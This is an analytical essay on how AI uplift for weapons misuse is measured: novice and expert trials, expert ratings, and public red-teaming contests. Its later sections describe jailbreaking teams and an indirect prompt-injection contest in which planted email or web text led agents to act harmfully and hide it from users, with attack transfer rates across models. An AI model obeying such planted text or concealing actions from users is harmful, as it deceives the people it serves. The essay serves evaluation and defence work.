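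The paper's most alarming figure is that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming the models' safeguards. This figure comes from an AI annotator that searched participants' written notes for complaints about safety filters. Nobody counted how often models refused or how often people got round a refusal. The 89.6% would therefore include people who never met a refusal, people who got past one easily and people who didn't write about it. The percentage also corresponds to 69 out of 77, but only 57 people took part in the whole study, so some may have been counted more than once. The annotator applied a separate label, "LLM refusal", to 25% of the records from people with AI and 22% of those from people without it, so it is hard to know what the annotator was detecting.

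The finding suggests that safeguards rarely interfered with these particular questions, but it is not a 90% jailbreak success rate. A question about why an experiment failed may look like ordinary science, and a model could answer it without anyone evading a safeguard.

### Why the two studies disagree

Someone who copies a model's correct answer to a multiple-choice question has finished the task, but participants in the laboratory trial who had a correct answer still had to carry out delicate work by hand, notice when it was going wrong and decide what to change. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

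The studies also measured success differently. The computer study counted each correct answer as a success, whereas the laboratory trial's main result required three successes from the same person. If one part of a job remains too hard for almost everyone, AI can improve performance on other parts without increasing the number of people who complete the job. In the laboratory trial, the hard part was assembling DNA. Fewer than one person in five managed it in either group, and the AI group did slightly worse.

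The time allowed probably mattered too. A beginner with 90 minutes to answer a question may run out of time before finding the right paper, so a tool that speeds up the search makes a large difference. Over eight weeks, people without AI have a chance to catch up. Half of the AI group had succeeded at keeping cells alive by day 31, and half of the internet group had done so by day 45. If the trial had stopped after a month, the gap might well have looked bigger.

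In a third experiment, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either an unreleased model or internet search. Experts who didn't know which plans had involved AI then scored them, and nobody carried the plans out. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports what it calls material uplift only for the radiological plans. The difference between written and laboratory tasks may therefore not fully explain when AI helps beginners.

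Their strict standard required an improvement that was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale. The improvement also had to appear both among people who wrote a plan with AI from the start and among those who used AI to revise a plan they had already written. A moderate benefit in biology could easily have failed this test. Still, a plan is more like the laboratory trial's core sequence than like a quiz, because it has many parts and a mistake in one can ruin the rest. The length and complexity of a task may therefore explain some of the disagreement that people attribute to the difference between written and practical tasks.

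### How much the novices differed

The three studies define "novice" or "non-expert" differently, so a participant in one would not necessarily have qualified for the others. The laboratory trial accepted only people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience. The computer study relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds, and one participant wrote in their notes about drawing on "past wet lab work". Gupta and colleagues required at least one relevant university course for every kind of weapon except nuclear, and excluded people who had completed a degree in the subject.

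The researchers excluded complete beginners because they thought beginners couldn't act on a model's advice. They excluded people with more training partly out of concern that existing skill would inflate the measured effect. That concern seems misplaced for a randomised comparison, since skilled people would end up in both groups. If they already wrote good plans without AI, including them would shrink the average difference. A better reason to exclude trained people is that most company safety policies focus on whether a model gives the ability to do serious harm to people who would otherwise lack it.

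People who met the same study's definition of a novice still varied a lot in skill. Active Site explains the low completion rate in its trial by saying that the chance of finishing all three core tasks is the product of the chances for each. Multiplying the success rates in the table gives 2.0% for the AI group and 1.2% for the internet group, or two or three people in total, but nine finished.

Unequal skill would produce this kind of gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a group succeeds at each of three tasks with probability 60% and the other half with probability 20%. The average for each task is 40%, and multiplying the averages suggests that 0.4³ = 6.4% will finish all three. The true share is

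(0.6³ + 0.2³) / 2 = 11.2%

and 96% of the finishers come from the stronger half. So when attackers have to succeed at every step, averaging understates how many will get through, the reverse of its effect when one success in many attempts is enough.

The gap in the trial remains after correcting for two possible causes other than skill. The rules allowed people to start on virus production only after they had succeeded with cells, and people who dropped out early failed at nearly everything. Among the 128 regular attenders, 26 succeeded at assembling DNA and 22 at producing a virus. If those successes had been unrelated, between four and five people would have managed both, but at least nine did. Hong and colleagues also found that statistical models that gave each participant their own level of skill predicted results much better than models that treated everyone in a group alike, including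 among regular attenders alone.

Too few people succeeded at the harder tasks for subgroup tests, so the researchers ran them only on the task of keeping cells alive. The tests therefore don't show what the nine finishers had in common, or whether the four with AI used it differently from everyone else. Of the traits examined, only non-verbal reasoning clearly predicted success. A score one standard deviation higher went with 1.9 times the odds of success (95% interval 1.24 to 2.94). Earlier biology experience made almost no difference, but the researchers had excluded everyone with much of it, so experience varied little among participants.

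None of these traits significantly changed how much AI helped, though the estimates for two of them suggest that it helped less prepared people more. The benefit of AI, measured as an odds ratio, was 0.68 times as large for each extra standard deviation of biology experience, and 0.57 times as large for each extra standard deviation of experience with AI models. Both intervals include 1, and the one for biology experience runs from 0.34 to 1.36. AI might therefore have been far more useful to the least experienced people, or somewhat more useful to the most experienced.

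A trial of this size had little chance of showing whether AI's effect differed between subgroups. If researchers split participants into two equal subgroups and compare the effect of AI in each, the standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall effect, so they need about four times as many people to detect a difference as large as the overall effect. With 153 participants, the overall effect on this task was itself only borderline significant.

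### What users failed to get from the models

Some of the variation was in elicitation skill, the ability to get useful help from a model. In the laboratory trial, some participants with AI hardly used it, while others used up to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Four in ten never uploaded an image, though a photograph can be the quickest way to show a model what went wrong in an experiment. In a post for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, the trial's co-author Luca Righetti writes that such trials measure the combined ability of a model and its users. A disappointing result may therefore mean that the model couldn't help or that participants didn't know how to ask.

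The computer study suggests that the users limited the results. On several sets of questions, novices working with the models scored lower than they would have by copying the best model's answers. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deferring is an unusual skill, and it is risky outside a quiz because people were poor at judging when an answer was right. When participants with AI said they were 100% confident, they were correct about 45% of the time.

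In the laboratory, however, people who used AI more were not clearly more likely to keep their cells alive, and neither were people who uploaded more images. This counts against the idea that the participants only needed to use the models more, but it doesn't prove that better use wouldn't have helped, since people who are struggling may ask more questions. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

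Beginners in biology may be experienced users of AI. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study had worked on testing language models or writing prompts, and Zhang and colleagues describe their novices as ranging up to "expert red teamers". Such participants suit a threat model in which the attacker knows AI well and biology badly, but the study's results, including the one about safeguards, may not apply to someone who is new to both.

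### Paid students and determined beginners

The participants in the laboratory trial received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study. They seem to have taken it seriously, since 128 of the 153 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Only 7% of those 128 completed the core sequence, so low attendance doesn't explain the low success rate.

In some ways a real attacker would have it easier. The trial's rules barred participants from studying the tasks at home, asking anyone for advice or using AI outside the sessions, and they had at most 156 hours of laboratory time. A determined attacker could keep going for a year, pay for help and practise the step that kept failing. AI helped participants with the early steps, but the trial can't show whether more of them would have finished with more time or remained stuck at the same hard steps.

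In other ways the participants had it easier, because they didn't have to find a laboratory, buy equipment or hide what they were doing. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge simplifying some of the tasks. The participants were probably more able than most people, too. The 127 who took the reasoning test averaged about 115 on a scale where the general population averages 100, and reasoning was the trait that best predicted success. A random sample of the public, or of people who want to cause mass harm, might do worse.

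These differences have opposite effects, and there's no good way to estimate the net effect. The more basic difference is that the researchers recruited broadly and averaged over everyone, while attackers select themselves. If only the most capable and stubborn beginners reach a laboratory, the nine participants who finished are a better guide to them than the 144 who didn't. Across both arms of the trial, 5.9% of participants finished (95% interval roughly 3% to 11%), including five who used only the internet. Even without knowing whether AI helped, the trial suggests that a small minority of bright beginners can learn these separate skills in two months when someone else provides the laboratory.

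### Cybersecurity and newer models

Most of this evidence concerns biology, but *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a newcomer to security testing for almost a year. The newcomer learned to use an AI agent built for hacking tasks, then tried to match the scores of 29 people who had entered a hacking competition the year before. This kind of case study can show where a beginner gets stuck and how the tool helps, but it can't separate the effect of AI from the participant's talent or a year of practice, because no similar person learned without AI. With only one main participant, it also can't show how much beginners differ.

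Such trials should be easier to run in cybersecurity. Much of the work takes place on a computer, so researchers can test the real activity against practice targets instead of relying on written questions. An AI agent can also carry out some of the steps itself, which a chatbot can't do in a laboratory, so the modest laboratory result is a poor guide to how much AI helps novice hackers.

The other limitation is the age of the models. Both February 2026 studies tested models from mid-2025, which were well over a year old by the end of 2026. The trial by Gupta and colleagues dates from July 2026, but they don't name the model, so it's hard to say how it compares with the best ones at the end of the year. They later trained it to resist the radiological misuse they had found and updated its filters, and when they tested it again, it no longer exceeded their thresholds.

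Newer models could change some of the laboratory results more than others. The models' answers included wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues point out that specialised biology tools released since the trial make fewer such errors. Better answers may not make up for clumsy hands or an untrained eye. Assembling DNA stopped more than four-fifths of the participants, so a model that removed most of the errors at that step could raise the completion rate a good deal, even if it were little better at anything else.

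Repeating the trial would be the direct way to find out. Righetti notes in his METR post that four new frontier models came out while it was running, and he proposes a new round every six months. The first round cost $1.9 million, but he considers finding people who can run such studies a bigger obstacle. He also wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict the results of a repeat. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. Most of the forecasters had just lowered their forecasts after seeing how far they had overestimated the 2025 result, so they may have overcorrected.

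## Tests with trained specialists

Two of the earliest experiments on AI misuse included trained specialists. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists, all with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 "student-level" participants who had taken at least one university biology course. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group also had access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

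Every participant answered five written questions, one about each stage of making and releasing a biological weapon. Assessors who didn't know who had used AI scored the answers out of 10. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students.

The experts seem to have gained more than the students, but OpenAI gave them a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing and gave longer, more detailed answers. The students used the ordinary version and spent time trying to get round its safeguards. About 10% of their conversations contained a refusal or an error, compared with 1% of the experts'. The students also weren't really beginners (their median age was 25), and OpenAI warned against comparing the two groups.

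None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. With 25 people in each arm, even an uncorrected one-sided test would need an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Showing that experts gained more than students would require their gains to differ by about one standard deviation. OpenAI pointed out that significance tests are designed to avoid false alarms, but that missing a real effect may be the more serious mistake in a test for danger.

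### Fifteen teams planning an attack

RAND's experiment used teams instead of individuals. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked 12 teams of three to each plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios. Each team was supposed to include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours in that time.

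Eight specialists in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9. A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores (the square root of their product), so a high score on one could not fully make up for a very low score on the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which gave it 2.37 overall.

Teams with AI scored an average of 3.30, and teams without it scored 3.52. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval for AI's effect from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The 12 teams' scores ranged from 1.98 to 5.11, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

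Mouton and colleagues also added three teams with unusual backgrounds to one scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI. The third was skilled at jailbreaking but had no background in biology or operations.

| Team in the same scenario | Internet only | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed skills | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Operational experience only | – | 2.12 | 1.25 |
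| Jailbreaking experience only | – | – | 5.24 |

The jailbreakers had the highest score of all 15 teams. But only four specialists scored their plan, and it did not go through the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point would put it at about 4.7, behind the best mixed team in another scenario but still well ahead of the other teams in its own scenario.

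Mouton and colleagues read the chat logs, spoke to the team, and concluded that it had done well on biology by reading the scientific literature carefully, so its skill with AI doesn't seem to have been the reason. Three diligent people without biology training had produced a better plan than teams that were supposed to include a biologist. This was only one team, but its result is a reason not to treat people's qualifications as a measure of what they can do in seven weeks. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had AI.

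Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both organisations may have overstated their results. RAND had announced that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, but it had studied only planning. None of the plans in its experiment, whether made with or without AI, was good enough to carry out.

Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the models have improved so much. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a set of virology questions where specialists average 22%. Some of the lessons about test design still apply. Later tests of specialists have usually removed the model's refusals for everyone and allowed days of work instead of half an hour per question, but they have not become much larger.

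### Controlled trials with PhDs

Few developers ran such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven companies, listed a trial for Anthropic but none for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. The comparison seems to have covered only recent models, since OpenAI had published a trial 18 months earlier. Anthropic's trial used groups of 8 to 10 contractors, who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

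To test Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic recruited 20 molecular biologists with PhDs and gave them up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological workflows. One group had the model and the other had only the internet. Expert graders gave the group with the model about twice the score of the internet-only group. But they judged no plan both highly creative and likely to succeed, and they did not broadly agree that any plan was either. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat the result as a warning only if the difference between the groups was significant and at least some participants fully succeeded.

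That second condition is hard to meet with such a small trial. If ten of the 20 had the model and none of them fully succeeded, the true success rate for similar people could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result is therefore decent evidence that AI improved the biologists' written work, but it only weakly supports the claim that none of their peers could have done the whole task.

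In another trial, Anthropic asked PhD-level experts to write a complete laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the scoring, which counted up to 18 critical failures. Participants with AI made significantly fewer than those without it, but comparisons between models are harder to interpret because Anthropic allowed a different amount of time in each round:

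| Model | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |

The ranking exactly matches the number of days participants had. People using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people using the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had one day less. With only three data points and different participants each time, nobody can separate the effect of the model from that of the deadline.

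After consulting experts, Anthropic also lowered its warning threshold from an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures to fewer than 1.8. Opus 4.6 met neither threshold. Its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 4.3, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results, so it would have met the old threshold but not the new one. The stricter threshold may well be right, because a protocol with four serious mistakes probably won't work. But an expert might find and fix those mistakes while a novice would not, so the number of errors that matters depends on who will use the protocol.

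### Ratings and estimates by experts

Most of what developers report about specialists is expert opinion. In red-teaming exercises, specialists use the model and then judge how helpful it was, with no comparison group working without it. Their judgments can reveal what a score would not show, such as the kinds of mistakes the model makes, but they depend on specialists correctly guessing how well they would have done on their own.

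More than a dozen virologists, immunologists and other specialists tested Opus 4.6 this way. They told Anthropic that it sped up literature searches and brainstorming, but complained of invented citations, overconfidence and poor judgment about which ideas were worth pursuing. Anthropic decided that the model did not need the company's next level of protections, but warned that it would be harder to reach that conclusion for future models.

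By June 2026, Anthropic thought that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and said that the decision about its higher threshold was much less clear than for earlier models. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, a post about the related public model, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks. These statements can be consistent with a finding that a model is below the threshold, because the threshold concerns replacing the rarest experts, and a model could greatly help many ordinary specialists without doing that.

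In the September 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, experts rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks, to 4, for insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, for saving an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists gave it a 3, for help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it a 0. The chemists' median was 3 and their mean was 2, although none of them gave a 2. Anthropic reported that no expert had yet given any model a 4.

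If the worry is that some specialist will find the model extremely useful, the two high ratings matter more than the average. The zero may come from someone whose questions were too hard for the model or who used it badly. Either way, replacing one of the three chemists could have completely changed the result.

In a separate exercise, Anthropic paired five PhD biologists with people experienced in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, a protective task that stood in for harmful research. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

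Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, the firm that ran the exercise, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. That is possible, but five teams are too few to establish it. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, that ranking would occur by chance one time in ten. Every team also had AI, so the exercise doesn't show how large the gap between specialists and generalists would have been without it.

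Anthropic ran similar exercises for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports. The corresponding estimate in the tests of Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Thirteen participants in the first scenario and 14 in the second thought that without AI they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed.

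The claimed savings are large, since 16 hours is only two working days, but nobody did the work without AI to check the estimate. Part of the increase from 8.4 to 15 days could come from longer or more elaborate reports, which would take longer to reproduce even if they were no better. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, agreed with Anthropic that the model was below its higher threshold for biology, but he doubted that these methods would detect a sudden improvement in advance.

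OpenAI's more recent *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the system card for a biology model available only to vetted organisations, describes benchmarks that industry experts helped to design. These benchmarks measure what the model can do by itself, and finding out how much it helps a biologist would still require a trial. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that OpenAI's threat model does include AI helping experts to create, modify and deploy known biological threats more easily.

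### Why specialists might benefit first

Some people who work on biological risk think that developers should worry about experts before novices. An expert already knows where her project is stuck, so she can ask about that one step. She also has the manual skills that most participants in the 2026 laboratory trial lacked. If a model gives her a better plan, she can try it, while a novice with the same plan may get no further than before. Written tests may therefore be a better measure of the danger from specialists than from beginners.

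An expert can make use of a model that is usually wrong. Suppose a model answers a difficult question correctly 20% of the time, and each attempt is independent. After ten attempts, there is an 89% chance that at least one answer is correct. An expert who can recognise a correct answer therefore has an 89% chance of getting one, while a novice who can't tell the answers apart and picks one at random still has a 20% chance. Anthropic makes a similar point about hacking tests for Opus 4.6, saying that occasional success may not help a novice who needs the model to do everything but could help an expert who is exploring possibilities.

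Real experts won't recognise every correct answer, and a model's attempts are not independent. Testers of Mythos 5.1 found it kept returning to the same design however they asked, which would make repeated questions much less useful. But the tests also support the idea that expertise helps people get more from a model. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Anthropic fellows with scientific training found they needed their subject knowledge to ask questions that got useful answers.

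Some past attackers were trained, too. People with graduate degrees worked on the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, and US investigators concluded that a senior biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Mouton and colleagues say that a biological attack by Aum failed because the group did not understand the bacterium it was using. A capable model might fill that sort of gap for someone who already had a laboratory and assistants.

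The evidence is mixed on whether AI helps experts before it helps novices. If it does, waiting for novices to succeed would mean noticing the danger late. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the experts gained more, but they had the version of the model without refusals. With AI, PhDs in Anthropic's test doubled their scores on a written task, while beginners in the laboratory trial finished no more often, but the two studies used different tasks and models. On some computer-based questions, novices with AI have outscored experts without it.

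Whether beginners or experts benefit first probably depends on the task. When a model can give a complete and correct answer, a beginner who copies it gains more than an expert who already knew it. When the work is long and the model's mistakes are hard to see, an expert should benefit sooner. This advantage will shrink as models make fewer such mistakes, and the crop-disease exercise hints that other biologists could benefit soon after specialists do.

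Novices can also hire people with the skills they lack. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes a case in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and then has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. This would remove much of the expert's advantage in physical work, provided the laboratory didn't notice what it was making. Neither of the 2026 novice trials covered this case.

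### Few experts, many novices

One objection to concentrating on experts is that they have less room to improve. Someone who already has a 90% chance of completing a task can gain at most 10 percentage points. There are also far fewer experts, and most have careers and colleagues that make mass violence even less likely than it is among the general public. If one person in a million wanted to commit such an attack, a country of 300 million would contain 300 such people, but the expected number among 200,000 biologists with PhDs would be only 0.2.

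That calculation assumes that motive is equally common in both groups, which nobody knows. It also counts people without considering what each could do. In this invented example, AI gives novices a large gain and experts a small one:

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People who attempt an attack | 200 | 5 |
| Chance of success without AI | 1% | 60% |
| Chance of success with AI | 6% | 62% |
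| Extra successful attacks | 10 | 0.1 |
| Harm per successful attack | 1 unit | 100 units |
| Extra expected harm | 10 units | 10 units |

Uplift in percentage points is two and a half times as large for novices as for experts, and there are 40 times as many novices, so AI leads to 100 times as many extra successes among novices. Each expert attack is 100 times as harmful, so the extra harm from the two groups is equal. If only one expert attempted an attack instead of five, the extra harm from experts would fall to 2 units, and novices would account for more of the total. If an expert's attack were 500 times as harmful as a novice's, experts would account for more.

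The table leaves out attacks that would have succeeded without AI. The five experts were already expected to carry out three successful attacks, causing 300 units of harm. If AI made each of those about 3% more harmful, it would add roughly 10 units without changing anyone's chance of success. An uplift trial that records only whether people complete a fixed task cannot detect this added harm. So AI may do little to raise experts' chance of success but still greatly increase the scale or novelty of what they do.

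Intent is probably the most important unknown. Mouton and colleagues cite a database in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years involved a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. These figures don't measure how many capable people considered an attack but gave up because one step was too difficult. A small amount of help could matter most to those people.

Specialists can notice that a model has started to solve a difficult problem before beginners can use the solution, so testing with specialists early can give a developer time to prepare safeguards for everyone. This is true even if specialists aren't the larger source of harm. The developer would still need tests with beginners to decide how many beginners those safeguards have to stop.

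### Why larger trials are difficult

Suitable specialists are scarce, and their time is expensive. With ten people in each arm, a trial will usually miss an effect smaller than about one standard deviation. Specialists also differ more from one another than beginners do. A recent PhD who has spent three years growing cells and a professor with 20 years in virology both count as experts, and random assignment can easily put the stronger people in one group.

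Tests would need fewer specialists if each person worked both with and without AI. Researchers would need two different tasks of equal difficulty, and half the participants would use AI first. If scores on the two tasks have a correlation of ρ, this design needs only (1 − ρ)/2 times as many participants as a comparison between separate groups. With a correlation of 0.8, 20 experts would give about the same precision as 200 split between separate groups. However, it is difficult to find two equally hard tasks where doing one doesn't teach people how to do the other. Someone who learns a better approach from the model on the first task may also keep using it on the second, without AI.

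Even a precise test is also limited by who agrees to take part. For its 2024 trial, OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check, and its experts worked in a supervised building without their phones. These sensible precautions excluded most of the world's biologists and probably many people with something to hide. A larger trial would usually be more informative, but OpenAI limited the number of participants because each one would learn something about making biological weapons, which creates a small risk.

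If specialists already score close to the maximum without AI, a trial will find little uplift however useful the model is. Developers' automated tests have a similar problem because models now score so highly on them. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests, argues that the company's decisions have come to rely less on formal tests and more on judgment as a result. The recent human exercises have had the opposite problem of very low scores. When no report scores more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, a model could become much more useful for the early stages of a project without any participant coming close to success.

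Outsiders can do little to check the resulting judgments. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that most of Anthropic's conclusion about that model depends on the model's failure to show good strategic judgment and expert-level ideas in red-teaming. To assess that failure, outsiders would need the tasks and the answers, which companies withhold for good reason. OpenAI published neither its full set of questions nor its scoring rules. The US government agency that tests Anthropic's models for nuclear risks gives even Anthropic only high-level results.

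Companies could publish more about the participants without revealing anything dangerous. They could list each anonymous participant's field, years of experience, familiarity with AI, hours worked and score. Readers could then see whether a low average came from a dozen similar people or from a few who found the model useless, and whether a new result came from a new model or from a new group of experts.

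## Public red-teaming contests

A company that can't recruit enough specialists can get hundreds of strangers to attack its model by offering prize money for successful attacks. Anyone can enter a public red-teaming contest and choose what to attack. These contests attract far more testers than any trial with specialists, but the organisers know very little about the entrants.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website run by the AI security company Gray Swan, lists 19 public red-teaming contests since September 2024, with more than $1 million paid in prizes. For example, in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, held in March and April 2025, contestants tried to make AI agents break their rules in simulated workplaces. The agents were models that could use tools such as databases and email. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper about the contest, describes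 a scenario in which the agent is a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the contestant has to get it to reveal someone else's records. Contestants didn't know which company's model they were attacking. AI judges ruled on attacks immediately, and contestants could appeal to experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

Half of the $171,800 in prize money went to the people who broke the most combinations of model and scenario. A second success on the same combination earned no extra points, and speed broke ties. Another $45,000 was to be split among successful attacks, and the first 50 newcomers to succeed could win $100 each. Contestants had to write every attack by hand and keep successful ones private until 30 days after the contest.

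These rules favour people who are fast and can adapt one idea to many targets. Someone who spent the whole month on the hardest scenario would have done badly, however impressive the result. Contests with different rules reward different skills. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, the winner of the prize for best single entry first jailbroke the model, which earned a smaller bounty. The winning entry showed that the model would confidently summarise laws that don't exist, a problem its published documentation had not warned about. In an account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the winner attributes the win mostly to understanding what the organisers meant by a "flaw".

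Job titles are a poor guide to who will do well. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the top performer on the company's original contest platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. Contests can therefore find talented people whom recruiters would overlook. But they mostly measure elicitation skill, since someone can trick a simulated clerk without knowing any medicine.

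### Paying people per attempt

Before these contests, companies often hired crowds of online workers to red-team their models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 US workers. Most workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, whether or not their attacks succeeded. Some saved time by writing one insulting request and changing a word or two in each conversation. These near-duplicates add little information, but they can raise or lower the overall success rate, depending on whether the repeated request works.

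About 50 workers made around 80% of the attacks, and some were much more effective than others. When Ganguli and colleagues accounted for these differences in output and effectiveness, their main comparisons between models barely changed. This suggests that an uneven crowd can still be useful for comparing models, but the crowd was less reliable for finding the full range of possible harms. None of the nearly 39,000 attacks asked for harmful computer code, although the models had trained partly on code. Anthropic staff, testing informally, also found a class of successful attacks that was missing from the workers' data.

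The workers also asked for things like bomb-making instructions, and the researchers didn't know whether the raters had the expertise to judge the answers. Paying for success, as Gray Swan does, discourages pointless attempts but gives contestants more reason to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### The contest published in March 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes and 13 target models. Gray Swan designed the contest with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other partners. Contestants wrote text that an agent would come across in an email, file or web page. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. For example, an agent asked to look for urgent emails might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

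The 464 participants had 271,588 chats with the models and submitted 67,634 attacks for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is a success rate of 3.2% per chat or 12.8% per submission. The rates differ because contestants could read the model's reply to an attack and submit it only if it looked promising. The rate per submission therefore depends partly on how well contestants recognised their own successes. A contestant who submitted only obvious successes would score close to 100%, even if each one had taken a thousand attempts. The rate per chat better measures the effort a success takes, though it counts rough drafts as failed attacks and misses successes that contestants didn't submit.

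Contestants succeeded in 0.5% of chats with Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest rate for any model, and in 8.5% of chats with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest. But they broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed and contestants had spread their roughly 12,000 attempts evenly, they would have broken it in about 30 scenarios. The 0.5% therefore combines scenarios in which the model was weak with others in which nobody beat it. A company planning to use the model for a task like one of those 13 has more reason to worry than the average suggests.

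The contestants had unusual advantages. They could read the whole conversation before writing their attacks, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any extra filters, and most of the models ran without step-by-step reasoning. The paper therefore calls its results an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That is reasonable for attackers who know less about the target than the contestants did, but someone more skilled than all 464 contestants could have a higher success rate even with less information.

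### How much a few people contributed

The 50 most active participants, or 11% of the total, accounted for about 88% of the chats, submissions and successes. If the same 50 people led on all three measures, they averaged about 4,800 chats and 150 successes each, while the other 414 averaged about 80 chats and between two and three successes.

The paper suggests that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. These figures are better evidence of effort than of skill, because people who make 88% of the attempts would get about 88% of the successes if they were merely average. But the similar success rates don't show that the two groups were equally skilled, since contestants chose their own targets. In a made-up example, an expert beats 12 easy targets in 240 attempts, then spends 760 attempts on a hard one and succeeds four more times. Her success rate is 1.6%,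 while a beginner who succeeds five times in 100 attempts on the weakest model has a rate of 5%.

The reusable attacks reveal more about individual ability. The researchers looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that had succeeded in at least three scenarios, and found five. Each of the four largest groups came from one person, and the fifth came from nine people. The largest group contained 63 attacks that worked, with only small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios (including four from a pilot round) and on nine of the models.

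If the author of those 63 attacks hadn't entered, the developers might have learned nothing about that weakness from the other 463 participants. Successes against two of the models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, also rose sharply at about the time contestants discovered widely reusable attacks. So a few people's discoveries may have noticeably changed the measured attack success rates for both models.

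Many contestants never succeed. In one set of results covering 26 models, Gray Swan counts 4,508 red teamers, of whom 1,179 succeeded at least once, averaging 133 successes each. Some of the others probably sent a few messages and lost interest, so the figures don't show that three-quarters of entrants lacked the ability.

### Attacks that work on other models

After the contest, Gray Swan tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Few attacks worked in the opposite direction. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time.

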